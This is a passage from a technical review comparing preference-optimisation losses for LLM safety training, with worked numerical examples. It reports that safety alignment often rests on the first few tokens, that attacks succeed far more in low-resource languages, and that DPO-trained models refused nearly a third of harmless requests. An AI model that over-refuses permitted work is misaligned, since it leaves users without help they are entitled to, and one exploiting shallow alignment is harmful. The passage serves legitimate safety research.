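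Suan's loss includes a term that separately penalises each listed response when its probability moves up or down from the reference. This prevented the fall in the chosen responses' probability. But Suan's attack success rates in the table are more than twice DPO's, so it didn't make harmful answers rarer than DPO did. Suan did avoid DPO's excessive refusals. The DPO models refused nearly a third of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, which are worded to look suspicious.

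The low rates somewhat overstate how well the training worked. The tests used nucleus sampling, which drops the least likely tokens at each step and so misses some rare harmful answers. Cherednichenko and Klypa also mark some of their attack success rates as irrelevant because the model's writing had become too poor. After SafeDPO, for example, Gemma-2-9B scored only 2.13 out of 5 for helpfulness, lower than before it was trained to follow instructions.

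#### The gap between safe and unsafe answers across languages

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, offer a different kind of evidence that margins matter. They took 100 safety prompts with a safe and an unsafe answer to each, translated them by machine, and measured how strongly three chat models favoured the safe answer in six languages. Their gap is the average log-probability per token of the safe answer minus that of the unsafe one. It involves no reference model. A gap of 1.58 means that a typical token of the safe answer is nearly five times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one. The attack success rate (ASR) is in the column next to each gap:

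| Language | Llama-3.1-8B gap | ASR | Gemma-2-9B gap | ASR | Qwen2.5-7B gap | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% | 2.32 | 0% | 1.87 | 13% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% | 0.69 | 9% | 1.81 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% | 0.76 | 4% | 0.78 | 20% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% | 0.44 | 14% | 0.69 | 21% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% | 0.42 | 24% | 0.14 | 69% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% | 0.41 | 26% | 0.20 | 98% |

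Within each model, a larger gap almost always goes with fewer successful attacks. The rank correlations are −0.94 for Llama, −1.00 for Gemma and −0.89 for Qwen. But the gap alone doesn't determine the attack success rate, since a gap of 0.69 goes with a rate of 9% in one model and 21% in another.

Six languages per model is a small sample, and the languages differ in more than the size of the gap. A model trained on little Swahili will probably assign both translations a low probability, which shrinks the gap, and it may also fail to identify the request as dangerous. The correlation therefore can't show that widening the gap would make the model safer.

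Zhao and colleagues tested that too, by training on the 100 original pairs and their translations into six languages, 700 pairs in total. Their method, MPO, moves the gap in each of the other languages closer to the model's own gap in English. On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, MPO reduced Llama-3.1's average attack success rate from 31.9% to 6.0%, while plain DPO on the same pairs reduced it to 14.7%.

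Not every way of widening a gap helped. Contrastive preference optimization, another loss built on the two answers' probabilities, raised the MultiJail rate to 44.2% but lowered the rate on a second benchmark, AdvBench-X, from 20.9% to 9.3%. When Zhao and colleagues removed the division by length from their own method, the MultiJail rate rose to 45.1%, well above its starting level. This fits the earlier point that length alone can produce a large margin.

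### Why the outcomes differ

The most obvious difference is that most pairs in the SORRY-Bench experiment compared two refusals, whereas Cherednichenko and Klypa, like Zhao and colleagues, compared a safe answer with an unsafe one. The DPO run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the closest match to the failed run, because it also started from a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters and used only a few hundred pairs. The model's attack success rate on the English part of MultiJail fell from 14.6% to 6.3%. The gold and filtered runs also suggest that the type of pair matters, because filtering tends to remove pairs in which both responses are of the same type.

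I find this explanation convincing, but the studies differ in other ways. The eight models in the *Suan* comparison had no safety training to lose, and they were trained on over 70 times as many pairs as the models in the SORRY-Bench experiment. All the models in these studies are small by current standards, with at most 12 billion parameters.

The effect on harm also depends on where the lost probability goes. In the *Suan* experiments, the DPO models refused far more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, so much of the probability that chosen responses lost presumably went to other refusals. That displacement is benign in terms of harm, though users would notice it. In the SORRY-Bench runs on all pairs, a good part of the lost probability went to compliance. The likelihood of the chosen responses falls in both cases, so the fall alone doesn't show where the probability went.

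#### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) suggests why compliance was so easy to bring back. Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the token-by-token predictions of safety-trained models and their base models on harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. Base models also tended to keep refusing when their answers began with a stock refusal, which made them look fairly safe. Much of the effect of safety training was therefore on how answers begin, and harmful continuations remained likely once an answer had begun to comply.

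If we ignore answers that change course midway, harmful mass is roughly a product:

H(x) ≈ P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose the second factor, the probability that a compliant opening leads to harmful output, is 0.95. A model that opens compliantly 20% of the time then has a harmful mass of 0.19. If training on pairs of refusals raises the rate of compliant openings to 50%, harmful mass rises to 0.475. Those pairs contain no compliant openings, so they provide no training signal about what should follow one. If the second factor were only 0.10, the same shift would raise harmful mass from 0.02 to 0.05.

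Training on pairs that do contain a harmful answer may not change the probabilities of its later tokens much either. DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, so a large margin relative to the reference model can come entirely from the opening words. The updates then become weak, even if the rest of the harmful answer is as likely as before, given its opening. This is compatible with the low attack success rates in the *Suan* comparison, since a model that almost never produces the opening will almost never produce the rest. But the low probability of harmful answers then depends on a few tokens, whose probabilities further training can change.

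#### Models that no longer write coherent text

A model can also stop giving harmful help because it no longer helps with anything. Cherednichenko and Klypa varied β for Llama-3.1-8B. At 0.01, which holds the model only loosely to the reference, the quality of the DPO model's answers collapsed, and they conclude that its attack success rate no longer measured safety. Zhao and colleagues found a similar limit when they replaced the English gap with a fixed target. Raising the target towards 20 made the model safer by their measure, but its general abilities declined until it broke down.

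Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, first tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language. The judge model counted every answer as a refusal but rated 96.2% of these refusals as low quality, because Qwen could barely write Hausa. Supervised training on safe answers improved the writing, but with the smaller of two datasets Qwen also refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. DPO then lowered that figure to 11.0%, but 94% to 95% of the refusals on harmful prompts were again low quality. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute this to the DPO objective, which rewards a preference between two answers and does not reward fluency.

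They also added 7,000 machine-translated examples, which they describe as pairs of safe answers that differ in quality. These made almost no difference to DPO. This is only weak evidence against the SORRY-Bench result, where pairs of refusals did real damage. The refusal rate here was 100% in every condition, including the untrained one, so the test had little chance of detecting such damage.

A model's measured safety can depend on how the benchmark scores incoherent answers. In the Hausa study, an incoherent answer to a harmful prompt counted as safe. The benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used count any answer except a relevant refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is unrelated to the prompt. A model that produced only gibberish could therefore have a measured rate of unsafe answers close to 0% under the first rule and close to 100% under the second.

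## Do unpaired and binary-feedback methods control absolute probability?

Unpaired and binary-feedback methods control absolute probability only for the responses in the data. Several of these methods grade each answer separately as good or bad, so their losses can rise when a refusal becomes less probable. DPO's loss can't rise in that case as long as the harmful answer's probability falls faster. But the unpaired methods measure each answer against its own probability under the reference model, or against a baseline that all answers share. They don't limit the total probability of harmful answers, and harmful answers outside the data can gain the probability that those in the data lose.

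Separate labels have two advantages for safety work. A developer can use an answer to a dangerous request without a second answer to compare it with, so even the prompts that Apertus always refused would yield training examples. Labels would also remove an oddity of the SORRY-Bench experiment, where most pairs compared one refusal with another. With safe-or-unsafe labels, both refusals count as good, and training pushes up the probability of both. This second benefit comes from the labels and not from the loss, because if a developer uses the same pairs with one of the losses below and marks the less preferred refusal as bad, training still pushes that refusal's probability down.

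*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) calls such losses pointwise because they raise the rewards of chosen responses and lower those of rejected ones, regardless of the gap between them. All the losses here use the implicit reward, written u⁺ for the chosen response and u⁻ for the rejected one. A response with a reward of zero is exactly as probable as it was under the reference model.

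### Cross-entropy and BCO

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from an ordinary classifier. It uses the implicit reward as its score for "this answer is good", and training minimises the cross-entropy:

−log σ(u⁺) − log σ(−u⁻)

Each term involves one response, so the two responses can come from different prompts. Jung and colleagues prove that for a pair this loss is always larger than DPO's, so reducing it also reduces a ceiling on the DPO loss. The reason is visible if we write both as single logarithms:

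DPO = log( 1 + e^(u⁻ − u⁺) )

cross-entropy = log( 1 + e^(u⁻ − u⁺) + e^(−u⁺) + e^(u⁻) )

The term e^(−u⁺) grows when the refusal loses probability, and DPO has nothing like it.

In the bad ending of the earlier four-class example, the probability of the refusal falls from 0.30 to 0.06 and that of the listed harmful answer falls from 0.10 to 0.001. With β at 1 and each class treated as one response, this gives u⁺ = −1.609 and u⁻ = −4.605. The DPO loss falls, but the cross-entropy rises from 1.386 to 1.802 because the refusal's term rises by 1.099 while the harmful answer's term falls by only 0.683.

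If the cross-entropy on a pair is below log 2, or 0.693, the refusal has gained probability and the listed harmful answer has lost some, because each of the loss's two terms must also be below log 2. This holds for any β, and a low DPO loss doesn't guarantee it. Between 0.693 and the starting value of 1.386, the guarantee is much weaker. At β = 1, for example, the loss improves to 1.235 when the refusal rises from 0.30 to 0.80, even if the harmful answer also rises from 0.10 to 0.15. A loss below its starting value ensures only that the refusal keeps more than a third of its reference probability at β = 1, and more than 1/59,049 of it at β = 0.1, a common setting.

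#### What the reward shift removes

BCO, the full method, subtracts a shift δ from both rewards:

−log σ(u⁺ − δ) − log σ(δ − u⁻), with δ = ( average u⁺ + average u⁻ ) / 2

Jung and colleagues treat the extra terms in the cross-entropy as an error that separates it from DPO, and this choice of δ minimizes that error. For our purposes, though, those extra terms were useful. In the bad ending, δ is −3.107, both responses are on the correct side of it by 1.498, and the loss falls from 1.386 to 0.404. In the good ending, where the refusal doubles and harmful mass drops to 0.03, the loss is also 0.404. For a single pair, the shifted loss equals −2 log σ( (u⁺ − u⁻)/2 ), so it depends only on the reference-relative margin, as DPO's loss does.

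A real run is less extreme, because δ is a moving average over many prompts. If nearly all pairs reach the good ending and one reaches the bad one, δ stays near −0.805, and the loss is 1.196 on the bad pair and 0.404 on the others. BCO's loss therefore rises when one refusal lags behind the rest, but not when all the listed responses fall in probability together. Refusals may well fall together, since so many of them are made up of the same few stock sentences.

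The shift δ is also sensitive to label imbalance. Standard BCO averages good and bad examples together within each batch, so δ moves towards whichever label is more common (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*). If nearly all the examples were harmful answers in the state of the bad ending, δ would approach −4.605. Training would then treat the refusal as already successful, and the upward push on it would shrink from 0.183 to 0.048. Ma and colleagues avoid this by keeping separate running averages for the two labels.

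BCO also corrects for the fact that good and bad labels often come from different kinds of prompt. It weights each bad example by the estimated odds that its prompt belongs to the good set. If 90% of the labels on some kind of jailbreak are bad, a harmful answer to it gets a weight of about one ninth. This weighting is a sensible way to make the two datasets comparable, but it reduces the penalty on the requests that a model most often fails.

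### NCA

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) rests on a guessing game. Someone draws a response either from the reference model or from the ideal model, the one that solves the RLHF objective, and a classifier has to say which. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive this loss for pairs:

−log σ(u⁺) − ½ log σ(−u⁺) − ½ log σ(−u⁻)

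The chosen response appears twice in the loss, with a full-strength push upwards and a half-strength push downwards. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), which compares such losses for speech synthesis, points out that the two balance where σ(u⁺) = 2/3, which gives u⁺ = log 2. At β = 1, the chosen response's probability should double and then stop rising, so a refusal that starts at 0.30 should settle at 0.60. At β = 0.1, the balance point is a 1,024-fold increase, which a refusal starting at 0.30 can't reach, so the downward push never stops its probability from rising.

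The NCA loss is 1.888 for the bad ending, up from 1.386, and 1.002 for the good ending. So NCA also distinguishes these outcomes, which have the same loss under DPO.

Chen and colleagues describe NCA as optimising absolute likelihood and DPO as optimising relative likelihood. The distinction is real, but the likelihood they call absolute is still measured relative to the reference model. A harmful answer whose probability falls from 0.60 to 0.30 gets the same reward, −0.693, as one whose probability falls from 0.002 to 0.001, although the first is still 300 times as common as the second after training. Neither the loss nor its gradient includes an upper limit, such as 1%, on the probability of harmful answers.

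### APO-zero and KTO

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, propose a family of losses that specify which way each response should move. The variant called APO-zero is

−σ(u⁺) + σ(u⁻)

APO-zero pushes the chosen response above its reference probability and the rejected one below. Its loss has no logarithm, so each term can change by at most 0.5 from its starting value. In the bad ending, the refusal's fall raises the loss by 0.333 and the harmful answer's fall lowers it by 0.490, so the loss improves from 0 to −0.157. APO-zero's loss is below zero whenever u⁺ exceeds u⁻, so it improves on the starting point under exactly the same condition as DPO's. Unlike DPO, APO-zero gives the good ending a lower loss than the bad one, at −0.576.

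A related loss, APO-down, is meant for data in which even the chosen answers are worse than what the model already writes. Its formula, σ(u⁺) − σ(u⁺ − u⁻), pushes the chosen response down and the rejected one down further. That could suit pairs of two harmful answers, which a plain comparison handles badly. On refusal pairs it would be a mistake, because it pushes down the good ending (−0.286) as well as the bad one (−0.786).

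KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, came earlier and needs no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took its shape from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. With equal weights on the two labels, the loss for one good and one bad response is

[ 1 − σ(u⁺ − βz) ] + [ 1 − σ(βz − u⁻) ]

Here z is a shared baseline, the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model. If z is zero, the KTO loss equals the APO-zero loss plus one. In the bad ending z is 0.646, and the KTO loss falls from 1.0 to 0.910. Without the baseline it would fall to 0.843, so the baseline makes the improvement in loss smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

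According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the baseline z discourages crude changes to the model. If the model makes a good answer more likely by changing everything at once, the KL divergence also rises and the loss barely improves. But because no gradient flows through z, it only alters how strongly training moves each listed response. It never directly pulls the model back towards the reference, as the KL penalty in RLHF does.

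Computing the true z would require sampling from the model, so KTO estimates it instead. It pairs each prompt in a small batch with an answer to another prompt, averages log( π / π₀ ) over these mismatched pairs, and replaces any negative average with zero. In refusal data, a stock refusal suits nearly any dangerous prompt, even one it was not paired with originally. If refusals lost probability on all these prompts, the estimate could reach zero, and KTO would reduce to APO-zero in a case where a stricter baseline might help.

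#### Saturation

The gradients of APO-zero and KTO are largest when a response's reward is at the anchor and almost zero when it is far above or below. The cross-entropy gradient on a refusal shrinks only as the refusal becomes more likely, so the further the refusal's probability falls, the harder training pushes it back up.

The difference is large at realistic scales. In the SORRY-Bench run on Gemma, DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 59.2 on average, which is a reward of −5.92 with β at 0.1. APO-zero would push up the probability of such a response with about 1% of its maximum strength, and cross-entropy with more than 99% of its own. APO-zero may keep the probability of refusals from falling that far, but it would do little to raise it once it had.

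Ethayarajh and colleagues see a benefit in saturation, because an answer that training can't fit may have the wrong label. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard but necessary. In their tests, replacing KTO's curve with a logarithmic one reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 42.5%. Removing the baseline reduced it to 49.5%. Guo and colleagues took the opposite view of saturation after KTO doubled the average length of a model's answers, from 113.6 to 235.6. They suspect that later examples lose probability while training works on earlier ones, and that the gradient is too weak to restore it when training reaches them.

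### The losses side by side

The table shows each loss applied to the same example, with β set to 1 and the exact KL divergence as KTO's baseline. In the last column, the refusal stays at a probability of 0.30, the listed harmful answer falls to 0.001, other harmful answers rise to 0.599, and other harmless answers fall to 0.10.

| Loss | Start | Good ending | Bad ending | Refusal unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
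| DPO | 0.693 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.386 | 0.501 | 1.802 | 0.703 |
| BCO (with shift) | 1.386 | 0.404 | 0.404 | 0.191 |
| NCA | 1.386 | 1.002 | 1.888 | 1.045 |
| APO-zero | 0 | −0.576 | −0.157 | −0.490 |
| KTO | 1.000 | 0.463 | 0.910 | 0.716 |
| **Harmful mass** | **0.20** | **0.03** | **0.501** | **0.60** |

Only cross-entropy and NCA rise in the bad ending. All six losses fall in the last column, where harmful mass has tripled.

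The gradients show how training would move from each of these points. Every loss here changes the parameters in proportion to w⁺g⁺ − w⁻g⁻, where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The methods differ only in the weights w⁺ and w⁻. For APO-zero and KTO, s(v) stands for σ(v) × σ(−v), which peaks at 0.25 when v is zero.

| Loss | w⁺ / β | w⁻ / β | w⁺ in the bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
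| DPO | σ(u⁻ − u⁺) | σ(u⁻ − u⁺) | 0.048 |
| Cross-entropy | σ(−u⁺) | σ(u⁻) | 0.833 |
| BCO | σ(δ − u⁺) | σ(u⁻ − δ) | 0.183 |
| NCA | σ(−u⁺) − ½σ(u⁺) | ½σ(u⁻) | 0.750 |
| APO-zero | s(u⁺) | s(u⁻) | 0.139 |
| KTO | s(u⁺ − βz) | s(u⁻ − βz) | 0.086 |

At the start of training, the rewards, the shift and the baseline are all zero, so w⁺ equals w⁻ in every row. On paired data, the first step therefore has the same direction as DPO's. If the gradients overlap so that DPO would make both responses less likely, or both more likely, each of these methods initially does the same.

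Unpaired and binary-feedback methods diverge from DPO once the responses' probabilities have changed. Suppose the refusal has lost some probability and the harmful answer has lost more. DPO still weights the two equally, but cross-entropy pushes the refusal up harder and the harmful answer down more gently, so the refusal tends to recover. If both have risen, cross-entropy pushes the harmful answer down harder and the refusal up more gently. NCA corrects in the same way, while APO-zero and KTO correct more weakly. As the table shows, KTO's baseline also places the fallen refusal further below the anchor, which cuts the upward push on it from 0.139 to 0.086.

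A learning rate that is too high can still overwhelm the correction. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that under KTO the rewards of both good and bad examples decline in that case.

### Harmful answers outside the data

In the last outcome in the loss table, unlisted harmful answers have a total probability of 0.599 and unlisted harmless ones 0.10. Swapping these two values lowers the total probability of harmful answers from 0.60 to 0.101, but leaves the refusal at 0.30 and the listed harmful answer at 0.001. The cross-entropy is 0.703 in both cases. Any other loss that depends only on the listed responses is also unchanged by the swap, because their probabilities stay the same.

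Such a loss can guarantee a low total probability of harmful outputs only by making the listed refusal so probable that little probability remains for any other response. But a model that gives the same refusal 99% of the time on dangerous prompts may also give it on harmless ones.

KTO with an exact baseline is a partial exception, since the KL divergence involves every response. Its loss is 0.716 when harmful mass is 0.60 and 0.535 after the swap. The loss differs because moving 0.599 onto a class that started at 0.10 takes the model further from the reference than moving it onto one that started at 0.50, not because one class is harmful. Had the harmful class started at 0.50 and the harmless one at 0.10, the harmful outcome would have had the lower loss. The practical estimate of the baseline doesn't sample the trained model's own answers, so it wouldn't capture even this difference in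 distance from the reference.

### PRO and the pooled response

Guo and colleagues go further than the other methods, because their loss includes the unlisted responses, at least as a group. Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) comes from their decomposition of DPO. For one pair, with Δ as the reference-relative margin, the decomposition is a short identity:

−log σ(βΔ) = −βΔ/2 + [ −½ log σ(βΔ) − ½ log σ(−βΔ) ]

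The term outside the brackets uses the label to raise the chosen response's log-probability and lower the rejected one's at a constant rate. The bracketed term is the regulariser. It equals the loss for a tied vote and is smallest when both responses' probabilities have changed by the same factor.

With many responses, the label part multiplies each response's log-probability by a score, which is the response's average win rate minus one half. A response that wins 90% of its comparisons scores 0.4, and one that wins 10% scores −0.4. The score doesn't have to come from comparisons, and PRO handles unpaired data by letting a developer use a safe-or-unsafe label or a numerical rating instead.

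The full regulariser would change the probability of every unlisted response by the same factor, but nobody can compute it. PRO instead groups all the unlisted responses into a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the listed responses, so no extra sampling is needed. PRO then compares each listed response with the hyper response and treats the comparison as a tie.

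In the four-class example the pool starts at 0.60. With β at 1, PRO's loss for pairs is 2.079 at the start, 1.971 in the good ending and 3.731 in the bad one. Its minimum is 1.725, where the probabilities are:

| Response | Before | At PRO's optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Listed refusal | 0.30 | 0.497 |
| Listed harmful answer | 0.10 | 0.036 |
| Pool of unlisted answers | 0.60 | 0.467 |

This improves on DPO because the pool can't grow without limit at the refusal's expense, and the loss has a definite optimum even though all the votes go one way. But the regulariser also penalises lowering the probability of the listed harmful answer. In the outcome where the refusal keeps its probability, PRO's loss rises to 3.094, mainly because the listed harmful answer has become a hundred times less likely. The rise in the probability of other harmful answers from 0.10 to 0.599 does not separately affect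 the loss.

PRO's optimum also does not determine how the pool's 0.467 probability is divided between harmful and harmless answers. If the proportions stay the same, the total harmful probability is 0.114, below the original 0.20. If the whole pool becomes harmful, the total is 0.503. The loss is 1.725 in both cases. The full regulariser would rule out the second case because it would multiply the probability of each unlisted class by the same factor, 0.778, but pooling removes this constraint.

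Guo and colleagues acknowledge that pooling loses the ability to tell unlisted responses apart. They argue that this is tolerable because the pool's total probability can't grow uncontrollably, and nearly every response in it starts with such a small probability that a moderate increase leaves it unlikely. This is reasonable for a particular response, but the total probability of harmful responses is a sum over an astronomical number of them, so a small change in each can add up to a large change in the total.

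In all their reported runs, Guo and colleagues simplify the method further by setting the pool's implicit reward to exactly zero. The actual value is close to zero because a pair of long answers has almost no probability, so nearly all the probability is in the pool before and after training. With this change, PRO anchors each listed response to its own reference probability, much as APO-zero does, but with a penalty that keeps growing as the response moves away. The approximation suits their chat data better than refusal data, where a single stock sentence can have a sizeable share of the probability.

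### Head-to-head comparisons

Direct evidence on safety is thin. In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2024) applied several preference methods to the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 11B. The model's overall safety score rose from 57.64% to 99.90%, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard 3 8B. On toxicity tests with adversarial prompts, average scores fell from over 0.6 to below 0.07. General abilities declined, especially mathematics, and Alami and colleagues chose a version of NCA as the best balance between safety and performance. This supports NCA as a compromise, but it doesn't show that judging each response separately makes harmful answers rarer than comparing responses does. The *Suan* experiments described earlier suggest the opposite.

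The remaining comparisons mix harmlessness with other qualities or leave it out. Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether each new answer was more helpful, harmless and concise than the dataset's preferred one. With β at 0.1, DPO's answers became much longer during training and its win rate dropped substantially. KTO's win rate fell by 6.64%, and PRO's stayed about level. When they tuned β for each method, KTO and NCA clearly beat DPO.

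They then tested PRO and KTO with extremely uneven labels, by discarding 99% of either the good or the bad answers and reweighting the rest to compensate. PRO has a separate setting, α, for the strength of its regulariser. The table gives win rates against the preferred answers:

| Method | 1 good per 100 bad | 100 good per 1 bad |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 22.56% | 48.33% |
| PRO, α = 2.5 (default) | 5.57% | 48.87% |
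| PRO, α = 10 | 35.24% | 50.64% |
| PRO, α = 17.5 | 57.21% | 47.83% |
| PRO, α = 25 | 52.02% | 47.94% |

With all the data, PRO had reached 53.37%. When bad answers dominated, both methods at their usual settings produced repeated and meaningless tokens. Raising β tenfold or a hundredfold didn't help. A larger α did, because α sets the maximum force of PRO's regulariser, whereas β mainly affects how soon the regulariser reaches that maximum. The left column resembles a safety dataset of almost entirely harmful answers, and it suggests that such data can ruin a model without strong regularisation. KTO has no equivalent of α, so the comparison partly reflects PRO's extra setting to tune.

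Ethayarajh and colleagues had found KTO robust to milder imbalance. When they discarded up to 90% of the good examples for Llama-7B and raised the weight on the rest, KTO still did better than DPO on the full data. In another test, they trained Mistral-7B with KTO on only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's answers beat the dataset's own 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error. For most tasks they recommend giving good examples slightly more total weight than bad ones, but they suggest the reverse where avoiding bad outputs matters most, as with toxicity.

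BCO's shift improved ordinary chat quality, even though it removes information about absolute movement. Jung and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels and compared its answers with GPT-3.5's. The model's answers won 12.18% of the time with plain cross-entropy, 13.75% with the shift, and 16.16% with the shift and the prompt weighting.

Anchoring helped more clearly on reasoning tasks. Chen and colleagues trained Mixtral-8×7B on pairs of right and wrong solutions. The model averaged 56.3% on eight reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks before this training, 50.1% after DPO and 57.9% after NCA. NCA also kept the probability of the chosen solutions from falling. They suggest that NCA suits tasks where the chosen answer is close to ideal, and that DPO may be better where it is merely preferred. A well-written refusal of a clearly dangerous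 request is probably close to ideal, but the milder of two harmful answers certainly isn't.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found a similar dependence on the data when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several versions of a 32,000-pair dataset. When the pairs came from GPT-4 Turbo lightly revising the model's own answers, the model's score on a benchmark of hard questions rose by up to 7.65 points with APO-zero and 0.55 with DPO. When the chosen answers came mostly from weaker models, the score rose by at most 0.80 points with APO-zero and 2.70 with APO-down. The benefit of raising the probability of chosen responses therefore depends on how good those responses are, and pointwise losses rely on the labels to identify good ones.

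## Does penalising the likelihood of harmful completions make them rarer?

Penalising a harmful completion makes that completion rarer, but the probability it loses moves to other completions, and the penalty doesn't control which ones. When researchers used such penalties to delete facts from models, much of the probability went to rewordings of the deleted answers. When they also taught the models to refuse, harmful answers outside the training data became rarer too.

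### Three penalties

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. For each token c that the model should avoid at some position, they added a term to the usual training loss:

−log( 1 − p(c) )

Here p(c) is the probability of c given the text so far. The term doesn't use a reference model, so it depends only on the absolute probability of c. If the term is below 0.01, c has a probability below 1%. The same formula would be useless for a whole response, because its gradient is proportional to the response's probability. Training would hardly change the probability of a long answer that starts at 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Unlikelihood training therefore penalises tokens one at a time.

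Welleck and colleagues tested likelihood penalties on repetition, using a model trained on Wikipedia articles. With greedy decoding, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in the model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Penalising words that had already appeared earlier in the same training passage reduced this to 28.3%. A further 1,500 updates, half of which penalised repeats in the model's own continuations, reduced it to 5.8%, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A simple program can find every repeat in a sample, so nobody had to list them in advance. Harmful answers are harder to penalise this way because identifying them requires judgement.

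Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on a harmful answer, by minimising

log π(y⁻ | x)

This loss has no lower bound and does not specify what the model should answer instead, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a gentler version, NPO, which is DPO without the chosen response. With u⁻ again standing for the implicit reward of the harmful answer, the loss is

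−(2/β) log σ(−u⁻)

Apart from the factor 2/β, this is the harmful answer's half of the cross-entropy loss in the previous section. Its gradient is the gradient of ascent multiplied by a weight:

W = 2π(y⁻ | x)^β / ( π(y⁻ | x)^β + π₀(y⁻ | x)^β )

The weight is one at the start of training and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes rarer. When β is close to zero, the weight stays near one and NPO is nearly the same as plain gradient ascent.

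The table shows how hard each penalty pushes down the logit of a single harmful token that had a probability of 0.5 before training:

| Probability now | Unlikelihood | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.0004 | 0.60 |

Gradient ascent pushes harder as the token becomes rarer, while the other two methods push less. NPO's weight depends on the probability of the whole answer, so it can become very small even with β at 0.1, where the decline seems slow for a single token. Once the log-probability of a long answer has fallen by 60, the weight is about 0.5% of its starting value.

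None of these losses includes the refusal or the unlisted answers. In the four-class example, all three are therefore lower in the bad ending than in the good one, because the listed harmful answer is rarer there:

| Loss | Start | Good ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | 0.105 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Gradient ascent | −2.303 | −4.605 | −6.908 |
| NPO (β = 1) | 1.386 | 0.191 | 0.020 |
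| **Harmful mass** | **0.20** | **0.03** | **0.501** |

### Why plain ascent damages the model

Suppose that each training step lowers the harmful answer's log-probability by exactly the step's weight. After 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, ascent has lowered it by 10, 100 and 1,000, while NPO with β at 1 has lowered it by about 3, 5 and 8. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that a simple classifier's parameters similarly move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, but only to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

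Lowering the log-probability further under ascent achieves little, since an answer at −100 is already practically impossible. But doing so changes parameters that also produce everything else the model writes. Ren adds that the squeezing effect is strongest when the penalised response is already improbable, and ascent keeps penalising such responses.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared the methods on TOFU, an unlearning benchmark in which a model learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen those authors, so the researchers used a statistical test to compare each model with one retrained without them. When Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget 1% of the authors, ascent brought it closest to the retrained model at the sixth update, but the match then got rapidly worse. The model's general ability soon dropped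 to zero and it wrote gibberish. When it had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain term (ordinary supervised training on material the model should remember) passed the test while keeping most of the model's ability.

NPO needs that extra term. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that, on a benchmark of news articles, the original model scored 55.2 for knowledge it was supposed to keep. The score fell to 0.0 after either plain ascent or NPO alone, so NPO's slower divergence didn't preserve that knowledge.

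### Holding up the refusal

Other methods still push down the harmful answer as DPO does, but also protect the refusal's likelihood. The simplest adds the supervised term −λ log π(y⁺ | x) to the loss, which prevented the fall in refusals in the SORRY-Bench experiment. The term raises the weight on the refusal's gradient to βσ(−βΔ) + λ, which never drops below λ however wide the margin gets.

DPOP, which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug*, acts only when the chosen response has become less probable than it was under the reference model:

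−log σ( βΔ − βλ × max( 0, log[ π₀(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁺ | x) ] ) )

The table applies both to the four-class example with β at 1. The last column again shows the outcome where the refusal stays at 0.30 and the listed harmful answer falls to 0.001, while other harmful answers rise from 0.10 to 0.599. Most of that added probability comes from harmless answers.

| Loss | Start | Good ending | Bad ending | Refusal unchanged |
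|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| DPO with supervised term (λ = 1) | 1.897 | 0.560 | 2.862 | 1.214 |
| DPOP (λ = 5) | 0.693 | 0.049 | 5.058 | 0.010 |
| **Harmful mass** | **0.20** | **0.03** | **0.501** | **0.60** |

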